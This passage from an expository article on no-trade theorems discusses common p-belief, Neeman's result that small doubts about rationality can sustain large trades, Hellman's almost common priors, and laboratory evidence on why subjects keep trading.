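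The evidence on learning is more mixed. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) found that subjects did not reach the no-trade outcome by thinking alone but approached it over time as they received feedback from the market. According to the published version, *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2011), trade comes closest to disappearing when the private clues are least noisy. But Carrillo and Palfrey's subjects kept trading despite plenty of feedback.

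Experiments with larger markets might distinguish traders who neglect the information in prices from traders who are overconfident about their own information. *Financial Markets Where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices* predicts that each trader trades more as the market grows if traders ignore what prices reveal. If they learn from prices but think others' information is worse than their own, trade may disappear as the market grows.

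### Common p-belief

Economists have been interested in doubt about other people's rationality because it might explain why even careful reasoners trade. The theory of such doubt replaces common knowledge with a weaker idea, common *p*-belief, which Dov Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on without end. If *p* is 1, this is common knowledge, apart from events with probability zero.

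In states 1 and 2 of the five-state market, trader 2 is certain that the state is 1 or 2, and trader 1 gives this a probability of 2/3. In either state, it is therefore common 2/3-belief that the state is 1 or 2, and so also that trader 1 values the asset at 1/3 while trader 2 values it at 1/2. Aumann's theorem rules out such a disagreement only when it is common knowledge.

Monderer and Samet proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common *p*-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman improved the bound to 1 − *p*. In the five-state market, the difference is 1/6 and the bound is 1/3. When *p* is 0.99, the probabilities can differ by at most one percentage point.

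Neeman argues that many real trades are common *p*-belief but not common knowledge. When two people shake hands on a deal, each knows that it has happened and that the other knows, but traders who send orders to a market maker don't know whether their orders will match.

### Large trades from small doubts

Neeman keeps the common prior and assumes traders are rational, except that each may act against their own interest with probability at most ρ, where ρ can be arbitrarily small.

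Suppose an asset is worth 1,000 with probability 0.98, 2,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing with probability 0.01. Bob owns it and learns only whether it is worth 2,000. Ann learns only whether it is worthless. The price is 1,000.

If both are rational, Bob refuses to sell when the asset is worth 2,000, and Ann refuses to buy when it is worthless. They can trade only when it is worth exactly the price, so neither gains and any fee would stop the trade.

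Now suppose that Ann has a one in ten chance of missing the bad news and trading anyway, and Bob has the same chance of missing the good news and trading anyway. Each then makes a mistake in only one case in 1,000. If Ann has not heard that the asset is worthless, she has about one chance in 1,000 of buying an asset worth 2,000 because Bob sells it by mistake, so she expects to gain about 1. Bob has the same chance of selling Ann a worthless asset, and also expects to gain about 1. Both now strictly prefer to trade.

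Usually the asset is worth 1,000 and nobody has made a mistake. Each trader then gives that case a probability of 98/99, so it is common 0.99-belief that both are rational and both want to trade. Over all cases, each trader gains as much from the other's mistakes as they lose from their own, as a common prior requires.

If all the amounts in the example were a million times larger, the expected gains would be too. Neeman proves that, for any positive ρ and any *p* below 1, some bet of unlimited size can be traded with common *p*-belief exactly when the traders' information overlaps so that each is nearly certain the other is in a position to trade, without this becoming common knowledge. With a fixed information structure, such trade disappears as *p* approaches 1. Risk aversion also limits it, since the traders' gains depend on rare, large wins.

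As Gizatulina and Hellman showed, such doubts also lead to trade when priors differ.

### Priors that are nearly common

In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman relaxes the common prior assumption instead of rationality. He takes the closest pair of priors, one from each of two traders' sets of priors, and defines the traders' "prior distance" as half the sum of the absolute differences between the pair across the states. This distance is 0 if the traders have a common prior and is at most 1.

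In the rain example, where trader 2 gives rain a probability of 0.5 or 0.4, the closest priors are as follows.

| State | Trader 1's prior | Trader 2's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/22 | 6/22 |
| 2 | 5/22 | 4/22 |
| 3 | 6/22 | 6/22 |
| 4 | 6/22 | 6/22 |

The differences add up to 2/22, so the prior distance is 1/22, or about 0.045. For the two traders who paid the bookmaker, it is 1/6.

Hellman proves that if the prior distance is *e*, it cannot be common knowledge that every trader expects to gain more than *e* times the bet's largest payment. In the rain example's trade at 11.5 cents, each trader expected to gain 0.5 cents and could lose at most 11.5 cents. The theorem limits their expected gains to 11.5/22, or about 0.52 cents, so no bet of this size could have given both traders much more. They would stop betting if a broker charged each of them a cent, because the fee would exceed the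 expected gain.

Aumann's agreement theorem has a similar extension. If two traders' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most *e*. The possible outcomes are therefore still limited when the common prior is relaxed slightly, though some economists had feared that any outcome would be possible.

Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, adds that the distance can shrink but cannot grow as traders receive more information. More detailed information splits a trader's old posterior into several new ones, and the old posterior is a mixture of these. The trader's set of priors therefore keeps all its members and may gain more.

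### How large the departures have to be

Magnani and Oprea's game shows how far people must depart from the standard assumptions before swapping seems worthwhile. Ann expects to gain from a swap only if she thinks the probability that the other asset is the valuable one is above 0.625. At 0.625, her expected gain before the fee is 0.625 × 8 − 0.375 × 8 = 2, which equals the fee.

| Departure | Smallest size that makes a swap look worthwhile |
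|---|---|
| neglects what acceptance reveals | gives a weight of 62.5% to the estimate based on her own clue alone |
| gives her own clue too much weight | counts it 1.6 times as heavily as the other's |
| doubts the other's rationality | thinks he accepts with a clue against swapping at least 41% as often as with a clue in favour |
| has a different prior, with both clues visible | prior distance of 1/4 |

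The last two rows describe more than small doubts. If Ann thought Bob was only 5 per cent as likely to accept against his clue as with it, she would expect to lose $1.64 on each swap. The subjects were 15 to 30 per cent as likely to accept against their clues as with them. At those rates, a fully informed trader would have lost between about 40 cents and a dollar. If two people with visible clues both want to swap, their probabilities for blue must differ by at least 0.25. With a common prior, such a difference could be common *p*-belief only for *p* up to 0.75.

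Carrillo and Palfrey's game has no fee, so smaller doubts might matter more there. In the average-number version, sellers who named a price lost 1.5 a round but would have gained 13.9 if every buyer had accepted. A seller would therefore have expected to break even if they thought that one buyer in ten accepted any price and the rest behaved as the real buyers did. Such doubt can explain why sellers made offers, but not why they set prices so low. A seller with this doubt should have asked for more, because a price of 50 plus half the seller's number never loses money and buyers who accept anything would still accept it.

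Doubt may still add to the effect of other mistakes. When Magnani and Oprea estimate a model in which subjects correctly anticipate how often others err, random error accounts for more of the trade, because people lose less by trading when others make errors. Their estimates also imply that neglect alone could lead everyone to trade and random error alone could lead about half to trade, while overweighting one's own clue could not sustain trade by itself. Removing only one of the three would hardly reduce trade.

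Neeman's theorem is consistent with these results. It guarantees that some bet suits the traders' doubts, but the experimenters chose their bets for simplicity. Magnani and Oprea charge each trader a quarter of the $8 at stake, whereas Ann and Bob would abandon their 1,000-unit trade if the fee were much above 1. Small doubts could support trade when costs are very low compared with the possible gains, but none of these experiments tested that case.
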